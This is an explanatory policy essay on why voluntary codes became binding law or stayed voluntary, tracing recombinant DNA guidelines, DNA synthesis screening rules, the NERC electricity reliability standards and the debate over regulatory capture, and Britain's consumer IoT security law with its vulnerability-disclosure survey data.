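Nobody has shown that genetic engineering caused a disaster on the scale of Bhopal or Chernobyl, so lawmakers would have needed another reason to make its codes binding. Scientists wrote the first codes in the 1970s, for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Companies wrote codes for selling made-to-order DNA in 2009. American law still does not require everyone to follow either kind.

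### From a voluntary pause to federal guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to DNA from another. They usually grew this "recombinant DNA" in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and some worried that an altered strain could escape and make people ill. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that used DNA from animal viruses. The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, scientists kept to it.

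About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to end the pause. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and others were biological, chiefly weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The participants advised against a few experiments altogether. The organisers had kept deliberate misuse off the agenda.

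The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this advice into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment, assigned experiments to these levels, and prohibited the most worrying experiments. Research institutions also had to set up their own biosafety committees (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*).

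NIH is not a regulator, so it made the guidelines binding through its grants. A scientist who broke them could lose funding. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the required approvals, and NIH withdrew some of his grants. Later versions of the guidelines covered all recombinant DNA work at any institution that received NIH money for such research, including work that others funded.

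The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money, and NIH could only invite them to comply voluntarily. This would have mattered little in 1974, when universities did nearly all the research, but investors founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, in the same year that NIH issued the guidelines.

### The bills that failed

In March 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that no existing law covered all of this research and recommended a new one. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission with authority over public and private laboratories, while the main House bill would have given that role to the federal health department.

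Meanwhile, scientists were becoming less worried about the risks. In June 1977 infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and their chairman reported a consensus that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not be made to cause an epidemic. Other scientists argued that bacteria already exchange DNA with other species in nature. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill that September, citing the new evidence.

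The scientists had also become effective lobbyists. Many had been willing to accept a federal law if it overrode local rules, which they feared more. But Kennedy's bill would have let towns and states set stricter rules, and the American Society for Microbiology and several universities campaigned against it. A milder House bill followed in 1978, but neither chamber voted on any of the bills.

### Cambridge and Britain

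Local governments could act without Congress. In July 1976, after Harvard announced plans for a new containment laboratory, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments and appointed a panel of residents to hear evidence. The panel accepted that the work could go ahead, and in February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that made the NIH guidelines, with some additions, compulsory for every laboratory in the city. Maryland, New York and a few towns also adopted their own rules. Biotechnology companies later clustered in Cambridge, so the ordinance evidently did not drive them away.

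By August 1978, anyone planning genetic manipulation in Britain had to notify HSE, the workplace safety regulator, and an advisory group that included trade unionists as well as scientists. The duty applied to both companies and universities. Ministers could impose it without a new statute because the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 already let them make regulations for dangerous work. Only notification was compulsory. The group's advice on precautions was not binding, although a laboratory that ignored it risked breaching the Act's general duty to protect people.

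### Adaptation or displacement?

Admirers of Asilomar think the American approach adapted successfully. NIH relaxed its guidelines in December 1978 and several times in the early 1980s, as scientists lowered their estimates of the risk. A statute containing the 1976 precautions would have been harder to relax. In the half century since Asilomar, nobody has shown that an experiment of the kind discussed there caused an outbreak.

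Critics argue that the voluntary guidelines displaced legislation. The historian Susan Wright argues that scientists organised to prevent legislation and that the expert meetings framed the risk narrowly, focusing more on whether a weakened laboratory strain could start an epidemic than on hazards to laboratory workers. The guidelines also gave legislators a justification for dropping the bills, an effect Malhotra and his co-authors later found in their experiments on voluntary programmes.

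The order of events gives the critics some support. The most direct test of the risk came only in 1979, when NIH scientists reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less infectious than the virus itself. By then Congress had dropped its bills to regulate private laboratories, relying on expert judgement and indirect evidence. Although that decision turned out well, it could have been a mistake.

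Britain too relaxed its precautions from 1979, and could do so easily because its regulations set the duty to notify and left the technical detail to advisers. This also weakens the argument that only a voluntary code could have adapted. The guidelines probably made it easier for Congress to drop the bills, but in hindsight the bills seem to have been worth less than their supporters expected.

### Why suppliers of DNA check their orders

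Biologists can send a gene's sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it to them, so they no longer have to extract the gene from an organism. In 2002 scientists in New York State used this technology to produce a working poliovirus without starting from a natural virus. In 2006 a Guardian reporter bought a harmless fragment of smallpox DNA under an invented company name and had it delivered to a house in London.

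A supplier learns from an order what the customer wants and who the customer is. Suppliers that screen orders compare the sequence with those of known dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check that the buyer is a real person or institution with a legitimate reason to want it. If something looks wrong, an expert reviews the order, and the company may refuse it or call the police. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a report by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compared more than 200 other points at which governments or companies could intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising.

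### Eighteen years from advice to condition

Seven companies formed a consortium in 2006, before the government acted. According to Epstein and colleagues, the founders wanted to prevent misuse but also to lobby for sensible regulation before anything went wrong. They wanted to avoid more laws like the 2004 one against making smallpox virus, which defined the virus so broadly that it arguably included the strain used as a vaccine. Suppliers feared that an ordinary order could make them party to a serious crime.

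For a few months in 2009, the industry looked likely to settle on a weak standard. A group of German firms had drafted a code that required human experts to examine doubtful orders. Two of the largest manufacturers then proposed a fully automated check, which was faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics objected, and the two companies had dropped the proposal by September. In November they joined three others in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol, much like the German code, required expert review.

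In December 2006, a federal advisory board recommended that the government make common screening standards compulsory and require federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that met them. The agencies that considered this advice preferred voluntary guidance, because they could update it easily and would not need to build a regulatory system. The Department of Health and Human Services issued the guidance in October 2010. Some companies complained that its standards were lower than those they already followed.

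Epstein and colleagues record how the advice of Gigi Gronvall, of Johns Hopkins University, changed with the circumstances. She welcomed the 2010 guidance as cheap and adaptable and opposed calls for stricter oversight, but in 2021 she testified for a Maryland bill that would have fined uncertified suppliers up to $1,000 a day. A local technology association replied that the matter needed federal regulation, not a patchwork of state laws, although no federal regulation was forthcoming at the time. The sponsors withdrew the bill. In 2022 California passed a weaker law requiring one of its state university systems to adopt purchasing guidance that favours suppliers with safeguards.

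In October 2023, the department extended its guidance to cover RNA as well as DNA, and to address laboratories, resellers and makers of benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory) as well as suppliers. The same month, President Biden's executive order on AI required agencies to make screening a condition of research funding. The resulting framework was published in 2024, eighteen years after the advisory board first suggested the idea. From 26 April 2025, scientists with federal grants would have to buy from suppliers that declared they followed the framework.

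On 5 May 2025, nine days after that date, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed the deadline by more than a year, and in the meantime specialists disagreed about what the rules were. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) stated in January that federally funded scientists already had to buy from suppliers that screened. Epstein and colleagues, writing in June, thought no such rule was in force and reported that researchers were confused about which guidance applied.

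The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026 and will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a much firmer system than the 2024 framework. Recipients of federal life sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the suppliers' screening systems, whereas the earlier framework relied on suppliers' own declarations. A recipient that violates the rules can lose its funding and be ineligible for up to five years, and one scientist's breach can count against a whole university.

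It is still a funding condition, like the NIH guidelines of 1976, and a later president can change it. NIST's new duties also depend on money that Congress may not provide. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Two bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would extend screening to the whole market. Neither had passed by mid-November, and NTI was already looking to the next Congress, which meets in January 2027.

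### Britain and the European Union

Britain, which had regulated recombinant DNA by law, chose voluntary guidance for DNA synthesis in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. The table draws on NTI for the American policy and on *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) for the British and European ones.

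| | United States, 2026 policy | Britain, 2024 guidance | European Union, proposed act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has a duty | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | Nobody | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU |
| Who checks | NIST tests screening systems and suppliers | No enforcement body | Member states audit suppliers |
| Maximum penalty | Five years without federal funding, plus liability for fraud | None | 5% of annual global revenue |
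| Status | In force by stages until October 2027 | Published | Under negotiation; adoption expected in 2027 |

DNA synthesis screening in Britain may not stay voluntary for long, since IFP reports that the British government has named compulsory screening a priority. IFP also cites a British study which found that it would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent. Such estimates depend heavily on how likely the analysts think a man-made pandemic is, and nobody can measure that likelihood well.

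New Zealand has put a screening duty in a wider bill on gene technology. That bill has stalled because politicians disagree about genetically modified organisms. They are not divided over screening, but the duty cannot become law until they settle their dispute over modified organisms or somebody moves the duty to another bill.

### How many suppliers screen, and what it costs them

Estimates of how common screening is differ widely depending on whether they count suppliers or market share. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, under 10%, have screening that outsiders can identify. Members of the industry consortium, who all promise to screen, hold an estimated 80% of the market, according to Jaime Yassif of NTI. Both figures can be right, because the consortium's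 members are large and most other suppliers are small. Some small suppliers may also screen without advertising it.

Yassif infers from the market share that about one order in five goes unscreened, and Hovde and colleagues give the same figure. The inference is rough because it assumes that no supplier outside the consortium screens and that every member screens properly. Researchers who have tested suppliers with trial orders report serious weaknesses, though the consortium called the best-known test misleading.

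Even 80% market coverage, which would be a great success for most codes, may not be enough for DNA synthesis screening, because a customer refused by one company can try another. IFP's modelling suggests that screening adds little security when few suppliers do it, and that the benefit rises quickly once more than half do. IFP therefore aims for 80% of companies to screen, which is much harder to achieve than 80% of sales.

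Screening costs a supplier money and mostly benefits other people. Free software can compare sequences cheaply, but checking customers takes staff time. IFP cites a study that put the cost at $14.04 per customer for a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI. The human check would equal 1.4% of the value of a $1,000 first order, but 28% of a $50 one. As DNA gets cheaper, more orders will be small, and a rival that skips the check can charge less and deliver sooner. AI should greatly reduce this disadvantage, but a supplier that sees no benefit to itself may still not screen.

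Companies that screen have therefore asked for regulation. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, the chief executive of a DNA company, says he wants Congress to create "a level playing field". In June 2026 heads of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting compulsory screening, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, a think tank that helped organise the letter. The companies complain about uncertainty as well as cost. Nearly all the suppliers and scientists whom Hovde and colleagues interviewed said that the biggest expense was not knowing how much screening was enough.

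Even a partial duty changes what suppliers do. IFP spoke to a German company that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. Uranium buyers responded similarly to exporters' conditions.

### Which conditions were missing

An accident would have helped to overcome the other obstacles to binding rules, but it was not necessary. Congress would probably have acted quickly after an epidemic that began with a mail-order gene. But Britain regulated recombinant DNA, and the European Commission proposed its screening law, without an accident. American interest has also grown without one. Mehta and Hopkins count 3 federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018 and 18 since 2022, and they attribute the increase partly to the coronavirus pandemic and to fears about AI.

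The lack of a settled standard does not fully explain why these codes stayed voluntary. Congress had one in 1977, when it could have cited the detailed NIH guidelines in legislation. For DNA synthesis, experts never agreed on a list of dangerous sequences. The advisory board said in 2006 that this would make regulation difficult, and in 2023 the department still hoped somebody would finish such a list. Its absence was a good reason for caution in 2010. But the 2026 policy went ahead without the list and directed NIST to maintain one, which the government could have done years earlier if it had been willing to pay for the work.

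The clearest difference between the two American cases is industry demand for equal rules. In 1977 the industry barely existed, and the universities that would have borne most of the cost campaigned against the bills. By 2026 the leading suppliers wanted a law because they were already paying for screening and their rivals were not. No such law had passed by November, although the Senate bill was then less than a year old. If the bill fails despite support from both parties and the companies it would regulate, industry demand will look much less important than its advocates assume.

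The remaining factor is a regulator with authority over everyone, which Britain had in 1978 and the United States lacked in both cases. HSE could cover private laboratories under an existing Act, whereas American agencies could attach conditions to their grants but had no general power over laboratories and suppliers that took no federal money. Each American code became compulsory only for federally funded scientists. Authority does not guarantee a rule, since TSA had power over pipelines for years without using it, and the British government has so far chosen guidance for DNA synthesis. But where an agency already has the power, a minister or official can make a code binding without getting a new statute passed, which neither American effort has so far managed to do.

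## Who writes the rules when an industry code becomes law

The DNA suppliers who want Congress to make screening compulsory would gain from such a law because it would also bind their rivals. The law could still be a good idea, but a company that asks for a rule usually has a view on its wording, and lawmakers who adopt an industry's code may end up serving the industry at the public's expense. Critics often allege this kind of capture, but it is hard to prove.

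### From Stigler to a standard of proof

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A powerful industry could ask the state for money, but new firms would then enter and claim a share, so it often does better to ask for barriers against competitors.

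Stigler's main example was limits on truck weight. By the early 1930s every American state had them, and trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railways. He found that the limits tended to be stricter where rail journeys were short and trucks threatened railways most. Concern for the roads can't explain why Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

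Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. Later writers attached it to his idea and often applied it loosely. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that many scholars infer capture from little more than the fact that an industry gained. Almost any rule benefits somebody, so the fact that the DNA suppliers would benefit is not enough to show capture.

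Carpenter and Moss ask anyone alleging regulatory capture for three kinds of evidence. The accuser should define what the public interest required, specifically enough for others to dispute. They should then show that policy shifted away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused much of it. In his New Rambler review, *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Philip Wallach calls this an "exceptionally demanding definition", and Carpenter and Moss concede that even their best case, the Civil Aeronautics Board, falls short of it. By Stigler's account, the board had not let a single new major airline start since 1938.

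Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule brings the public $100 million in benefits and costs $40 million to follow. If industry influence wastes $30 million of the benefit, the rule still has a net benefit of $30 million, and the capture is weak. If it wastes $70 million, the public would be better off without the rule, and the capture is strong. Stigler worried mostly about industries that use regulation against competitors. For safety codes, the more likely problem is what they call corrosive capture, in which companies make a rule less strict or less costly than the public interest requires.

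Regulators in technical fields have to rely on companies for information, but this alone is not capture. In *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of the same book, Moss and Carpenter describe the political scientist Nolan McCarty's argument that decisions in complex fields can look favourable to industry even when the regulator is pursuing the public interest. McCarty adds that the result may still be better for the public than either a ban or no regulation.

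### Where an industry can shape a code

Companies can influence a code at five points:

- Choice of topics: a code cannot restrain anything its authors leave off the agenda, and a project that never starts leaves few documents behind.
- Drafting: an exception or a vague phrase can let a company decide for itself whether it has complied.
- Supply of information: companies usually know more than anyone else about what a precaution would cost, and may exaggerate.
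- Revision: if updating takes years, an easy requirement stays in force for years.
- Enforcement: inspectors who depend on the industry may overlook breaches or settle them cheaply.

Evidence of intent is rare, but drafts, comment letters and votes can often show whether the text moved towards what the industry had said it wanted, whether there was a defensible public reason for the change, and who had the power to block a stricter version.

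If engineers persuade a committee that a proposed setting would shut down healthy generators, the committee has a good public reason to move the text towards what the industry prefers, and it is simply using the engineers' expertise. The Texas truck limit fails the second question, because a truck that serves two stations does no more harm to the road than a truck that serves one. The third question matters because an industry that can block strict versions of a rule may never need to lobby for a weak one.

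### The bill that the electricity industry wrote

A failure on one company's power lines can black out its neighbours, so utilities have good reason to care about each other's standards. In 1962 they formed an informal committee that wrote voluntary operating guides. In November 1965 a blackout cut off more than 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada. On the advice of federal regulators, the industry founded a council in 1968, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to write voluntary reliability criteria. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) reports that early compliance depended entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest. First and Faugust are lawyers at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which now oversees NERC, so they are well informed but not neutral.

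Peer pressure looked less dependable in the 1990s, when the government opened the industry to competition. A NERC panel and a federal task force both concluded that the rules had to become enforceable. By 1998 several draft bills were circulating. NERC, its members and the Department of Energy merged them, and in February 1999 NERC's board approved an agreed text. Its supporters included the associations of private utilities, public utilities, rural cooperatives and large industrial customers, as well as the energy trader Enron. Members of Congress put the text into several bills, but none passed.

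On 14 August 2003 a blackout that began in Ohio spread to eight states and parts of Canada, leaving more than 50 million people without power and causing about $10 billion in losses. Trees had touched power lines, and operators with poor alarms and too little training had not understood what was happening. A joint American and Canadian task force found that companies' violations of NERC's voluntary standards had contributed directly to the blackout. Its first recommendation was to make the standards compulsory. Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of August 2005 and, according to First and Faugust, used the industry's 1999 text "almost verbatim".

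The same proposal failed before a disaster and passed after it, so this case is even better evidence than Chernobyl for the disaster view. However, the earlier bills would also have restructured the electricity market, so Congress may have had other objections to them. The blackout determined when the law passed, but the industry had settled most of the wording four years earlier.

### Who drafts, who votes and who can refuse

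FERC certified NERC as the official standards body in 2006. A team of technical experts drafts each standard, and ten groups of interested parties vote on it. A standard normally needs a two-thirds majority to pass. According to FERC's public guide, the groups include generators, transmission operators and industrial customers, but not individual households. NERC's board, which must be independent of the companies, then approves the text and sends it to FERC.

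FERC can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to address a particular subject. FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024) explains that Congress did not authorise FERC to write standards itself. FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, but it does not presume that a proposal deserves approval. In 2006 it warned that it would not accept a compromise based on the industry's least effective practice if that left the grid poorly protected. A company that breaches an approved standard can be fined more than $1 million a day.

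NERC submitted 107 standards in 2006, many of them based on its old voluntary criteria. In March 2007 FERC approved 83 and asked for more information about the other 24. It also ordered changes to 56 of the 83, with more than 330 instructions. This let FERC put a flawed rule into force while NERC wrote a better one. FERC has often approved standards and ordered changes to them at the same time, and by May 2025 it had sent back only three proposed standards.

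### "Reasonable business judgment"

NERC adopted a voluntary cybersecurity standard in 2003 and proposed eight compulsory ones in August 2006. Companies were to apply the compulsory standards using "reasonable business judgment". NERC explained in its guidance that courts generally do not overrule such judgment except in extreme circumstances, so a company could largely have decided for itself how much security was enough. Some requirements also had an exception that let a company accept a risk instead of dealing with it.

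FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008) approved all eight standards but ordered NERC to remove both provisions. FERC reasoned that an attack on one company's systems could affect the entire grid, so that company's business interests were the wrong measure. It also ordered outside review of companies' lists of their critical assets. First and Faugust count 106 ordered changes in all.

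The industry was divided over the business judgment phrase. NERC agreed that it should go, and so did the rural cooperatives' association, which thought it would practically let companies exempt themselves. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents private utilities, replied that the phrase let companies choose how to comply but not whether to. Tampa Electric wanted to keep it and feared that companies would otherwise have to buy expensive controls that added no security. FERC accepted that cost was a legitimate consideration, but the standards already let companies choose their own solutions.

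NERC removed the two provisions in version 2 of the standards, which FERC approved in September 2009. The other ordered changes took much longer, and versions 2 and 3 made only some of them, according to FERC's *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards*. NERC's board approved version 5 in November 2012, and NERC said it covered all the remaining changes. FERC approved version 5 in November 2013, nearly six years after the original order, in *Version 5 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2013). Companies could skip version 4. The compliance dates set at that point were April 2016 for the more important systems and April 2017 for the rest, according to the National Law Review's *Electric Reliability Actions November 21 2013 Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2013).

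The delay mattered because the early versions let each company decide which of its assets were critical. In April 2009 NERC's head of security, Michael Assante, told the industry that only 29% of the companies that owned or operated power stations had reported at least one critical asset. Pipeline companies used the same freedom in a similar way under TSA's guidelines, but those were voluntary, while the electricity rule was already law.

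Each part of version 5 won between 79% and 96% of the industry's votes. Outright opposition was evidently not the main obstacle by then, although drafters who need two-thirds of the vote may avoid proposing anything that would fall short.

### Sound rules, slowly made

First and Faugust give evidence for and against the system. In its favour, the standards have dealt with the known causes of the 2003 blackout. Companies must now manage the trees near their lines, and in the two decades after the Act no contact with a tree caused a spreading blackout. The worst tree-contact incident, in 2007, cut off about 40,000 customers. But major blackouts followed human errors in Florida in 2008 and the Southwest in 2011. First and Faugust acknowledge that luck may explain part of the record, and there is no comparable grid without the rules.

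Industry involvement has probably also made the rules more workable. In 2012 FERC invited NERC to identify requirements that were redundant or did little for reliability, and it later approved the removal of 34. About 70 more were removed after a second review. Early enforcement was not lenient either. Regional bodies, most of which grew out of the old voluntary councils, documented trivial breaches as thoroughly as serious ones. Companies had more than 1,200 reported violations in 2008, and the resulting backlog was so large that in October 2009 NERC bundled 564 proposed penalties, mostly for older and minor breaches, into one filing.

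The main criticism is that NERC was slow. In 2007 it expected most standards to take 12 months and complicated ones 15, but the average was nearly 22. After three years it had answered only about 15% of FERC's instructions from 2007. Companies blamed the number and detail of the instructions, which took their engineers away from other work. But by March 2016 NERC had dealt with 773 of the 819 instructions issued since 2007.

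FERC suspected that voting was part of the problem. In 2010 it complained of "balloting down", in which industry voters held up a change that FERC had ordered, and it told NERC to find a way to bypass them. Since 2011 NERC's board has been able to hold a vote with a lower threshold of 60%, or have a compliant draft written without the usual process. The board first used this power in 2024, after voters had repeatedly rejected a standard for solar, wind and similar equipment because they disagreed about exemptions for older installations. A conference produced a compromise that passed.

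The worst failure concerned freezing weather, for which NERC decided in 2013 not to write a standard. It had begun work on one after a cold spell disrupted the south-western grid in 2011, but ended the project when one of its committees ranked extreme weather as a low priority and considered NERC's voluntary guidelines adequate. As late as 2019, a third of the generating companies in one survey had made no provision for winter. In February 2021, freezing weather in Texas led to the largest controlled power cut in American history, and hundreds of people died. NERC had resumed work after another cold spell in 2018, but did not submit its first binding cold-weather standards until June 2021.

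In 2013, NERC used its voluntary guidelines as a reason not to write a binding rule. The guidelines displaced a rule within a system that Congress had created to make rules binding. First and Faugust call the decision perhaps one of NERC's "most regrettable missteps". A binding standard might not have prevented the Texas disaster, however, since gas supplies failed as well as power stations.

### Was the grid code captured?

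The table applies the three questions to five decisions.

| Decision | Towards the industry's stated preference? | Defensible public reason? | Who could block a stricter version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting an industry-based body draft, 2005 | Yes, almost word for word | Yes: technical knowledge, and a grid shared with Canada | Congress |
| "Reasonable business judgment", 2006 | Yes for some utilities; others objected | Weak, since the standards were already flexible | Industry voters |
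| Delaying ordered changes, to 2010 | Yes, where voters rejected drafts | Sometimes: the workload was heavy | Industry voters, until the 2011 rule |
| Dropping the cold-weather project, 2013 | Unclear, though it spared generators expense | Weak after the 2011 disruption | NERC, unless FERC ordered a standard |
| Removing redundant requirements, from 2013 | Yes | Yes: they added little protection | FERC |

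This falls short of proof by Carpenter and Moss's standard, partly because First and Faugust report no evidence that companies set out to stop the cold-weather project. Strong capture is very unlikely, because the public would hardly be safer with the voluntary system that failed in 2003. A moderate amount of weak, corrosive capture is more plausible, and the best evidence is that similar exemptions kept appearing. NERC's second set of cold-weather standards let a generating company declare itself exempt for technical, commercial or operational reasons. FERC approved the set in 2023, fifteen years after its ruling on business judgment, but ordered objective criteria for the exemptions and someone to review them.

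In both cases the industry had approved the exemption by vote, and FERC objected only when it received the text. A regulator that reviews every draft can correct much of what an industry writes into a code, even if that takes years, but it is less likely to notice omissions. FERC could have ordered a cold-weather standard at any time in the eight years between the end of the first project and the Texas disaster, but it received no draft to review.

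## Whether binding force changes what companies do: connected devices in Britain

Most of the codes described so far lack a yearly measure of the same practice before and after it became compulsory. Britain's code for internet-connected consumer devices has one, which a security consultancy began in 2018, when the government published the code, and continued after part of the code became law in 2024.

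### Sixty-two passwords

Many cameras, routers and baby monitors used to leave the factory with the same username and password, such as "admin" for both, which anyone could find online. In 2016 malicious software called Mirai took over such devices by trying a list of 62 standard passwords. *Mandating security requirements for consumer 'IoT' products* (2019), an impact assessment by Britain's digital ministry, DCMS, cites reports that Mirai controlled as many as 600,000 devices at its peak. Its operators used them to flood websites and internet companies with traffic. Many of the devices could not receive software updates, so nobody could easily fix them.

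Manufacturers had little reason to prevent this, because device owners and the targets bore the losses from an attack. Customers couldn't reward careful companies either, because they couldn't tell a secure camera from an insecure one. In a survey of 6,482 consumers for DCMS, about half put security among the four most important kinds of information when choosing a device. Of the others, 72% said they had assumed security was already built in.

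### Thirteen guidelines and three duties

The government published its Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security on 14 October 2018. IoT, the Internet of Things, means everyday objects that connect to the internet. The code's 13 guidelines advise manufacturers to avoid default passwords, publish a way to report security flaws, keep software updated, store credentials securely, encrypt communications, leave attackers few openings, and check that nobody has altered the software. They also advise manufacturers to protect personal data, keep devices working through outages, watch usage data for anomalies, make personal data easy to delete, make devices easy to install, and check the data that devices receive.

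On the day the code was published, ministers said in the UK Government's *Government response to the Secure by Design informal consultation* (2018) that they wanted "appropriate aspects" of it to be legally enforceable. They began consulting on a law on 1 May 2019, less than seven months later.

ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in February 2019 and a European standard, EN 303 645, in 2020. Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in December 2022, and the duties took effect on 29 April 2024, five and a half years after the code. Manufacturers declare their own compliance, with no outside testing. The law presumes that a product complies if it meets the European standard, according to InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act*. The code's advice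 therefore also entered British law indirectly, through a standard based on it.

Only the first three guidelines became duties, and two of those lost much of their content.

| Guideline | What the code advises | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Passwords | No default passwords shared between devices | The same, and no easily guessed ones |
| 2. Reporting flaws | Publish a contact and act on reports promptly | Publish a contact and say when people who report flaws will hear back |
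| 3. Updates | Provide timely security updates and explain how long they will last | Publish the minimum period for which updates will last |

The password rule makes the product itself safer, while the other two mainly require companies to publish information. None of the three sets a deadline for fixing reported flaws or a minimum period for providing updates.

DCMS's *Government response to the Regulatory proposals for consumer Internet of Things (IoT)* (2020) explains why ministers started with three of the 13 guidelines. They considered these the most important, wanted to give manufacturers time to adapt, and noted that some of the other ten do not apply to every device. Several respondents wanted all 13 or at least more than three, and one feared a "race to the bottom" in which companies would do the compulsory minimum and ignore the rest. The earlier impact assessment estimated the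 net benefit over ten years at about £2.1 billion for three guidelines and £3.1 billion for all 13. These estimates excluded the cost of redesigning products, which officials expected to be significant, so they do not show which option was better.

According to the government's own mapping, eight of the ten remaining guidelines already overlapped in principle with existing law, mainly data protection law. The gap was therefore smaller than it looks, although data protection law covers only personal data and was not written for device makers.

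Ministers promised to add more requirements later. Matt Warman, the minister responsible, wrote in the 2020 response, "But we will not stop there." Nearly seven years later, the UK Government's guidance for businesses, *Regulations*, still lists three requirements. The one amendment it mentions, from February 2025, exempted certain vehicles. A staged approach can make a first law easier to pass, but there may be less pressure for the next stage once that law exists.

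### Eight years of counting

Copper Horse, the consultancy behind the survey, measures compliance with the second guideline because outsiders can check whether a company has published a way for security researchers to report flaws. Each year its researchers look through the best-seller lists of retailers around the world, note who makes the connected products, and search each manufacturer's website. David Rogers, who runs the firm, helped write the British code and may want it to succeed, but anyone can download the data and repeat the check.

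| Year | Manufacturers with a way to report flaws | Stage of the British rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.70% | Code published |
| 2019 | 13.30% | Consultation on a law |
| 2020 | 18.90% | Government response; European standard |
| 2021 | 21.60% | Bill introduced |
| 2022 | 27.11% | Act passed |
| 2023 | 23.99% | Detailed regulations made |
| 2024 | 35.59% | Duties in force from April |
| 2025 | 40.53% | First full year |

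The share rose by 14.29 percentage points between 2018 and 2023, or about 2.9 a year, and by 16.54 points between 2023 and 2025, or about 8.3 a year. On these figures, adoption was nearly three times as fast once the law arrived.

That comparison overstates the law's effect, because 2023 was an unusual year. Neve and Rogers (2024), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP) Usage in Global Consumer IoT*, explain that the survey grew from 332 manufacturers to 446 that year. The number with a policy rose from 90 to 107, but the share fell because most of the added companies had none. Using 2023 as the dividing year therefore makes the earlier rise look slower and the later rise look faster. If 2022 is the dividing year instead, the share rose by an average of about 4.4 percentage points a year before it and 4.5 after, so the acceleration almost disappears. But this version probably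 understates the law's effect, since the wider sample contains more obscure companies, which are slower to adopt policies.

In 2024 the number of companies with a vulnerability disclosure policy rose by 56, but only 34 manufacturers joined the list, so many established companies must have adopted a policy around the time the law took effect. The next year was more ordinary. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) records 24 companies that gained a policy and five that lost one, including Tefal, whose product manuals pointed to a web page that no longer worked. That is a net gain of 19 among the roughly 420 companies that stayed on the list, or about 4.5 percentage points.

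The law therefore seems to have produced one large jump, after which progress returned to roughly its old pace. Panesar and colleagues describe the result as a continued trend "but not an accelerated trend", and do not expect every manufacturer to have a policy until around 2040.

### Other reasons for the rise

The survey also covers companies worldwide, while the duty applies only to products sold to British consumers. Counting companies that the duty doesn't cover, such as one that sells smart lights only in Brazil, makes the law look weaker than it is. But few of the companies that must comply are British. *Cyber Security of Consumer IoT*, a study for the science ministry (DSIT), mapped 394 manufacturers and placed 134 in the United States, 83 in China and 67 in Britain.

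Companies had known since October 2018 that a law was likely, so some of the adoption before 2024 was probably early compliance that would not have happened without the threat of regulation. The same study surveyed manufacturers in the months before the deadline and found that most were reading the legislation and preparing their declarations. Only 33 companies took part, though, and companies willing to answer questions about a new law are likely to be better prepared than the rest.

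The United States launched a voluntary security label in March 2024, and the European Union adopted a much broader law that October. A manufacturer that published a policy in 2025 might have done so because of the EU law, not the British one.

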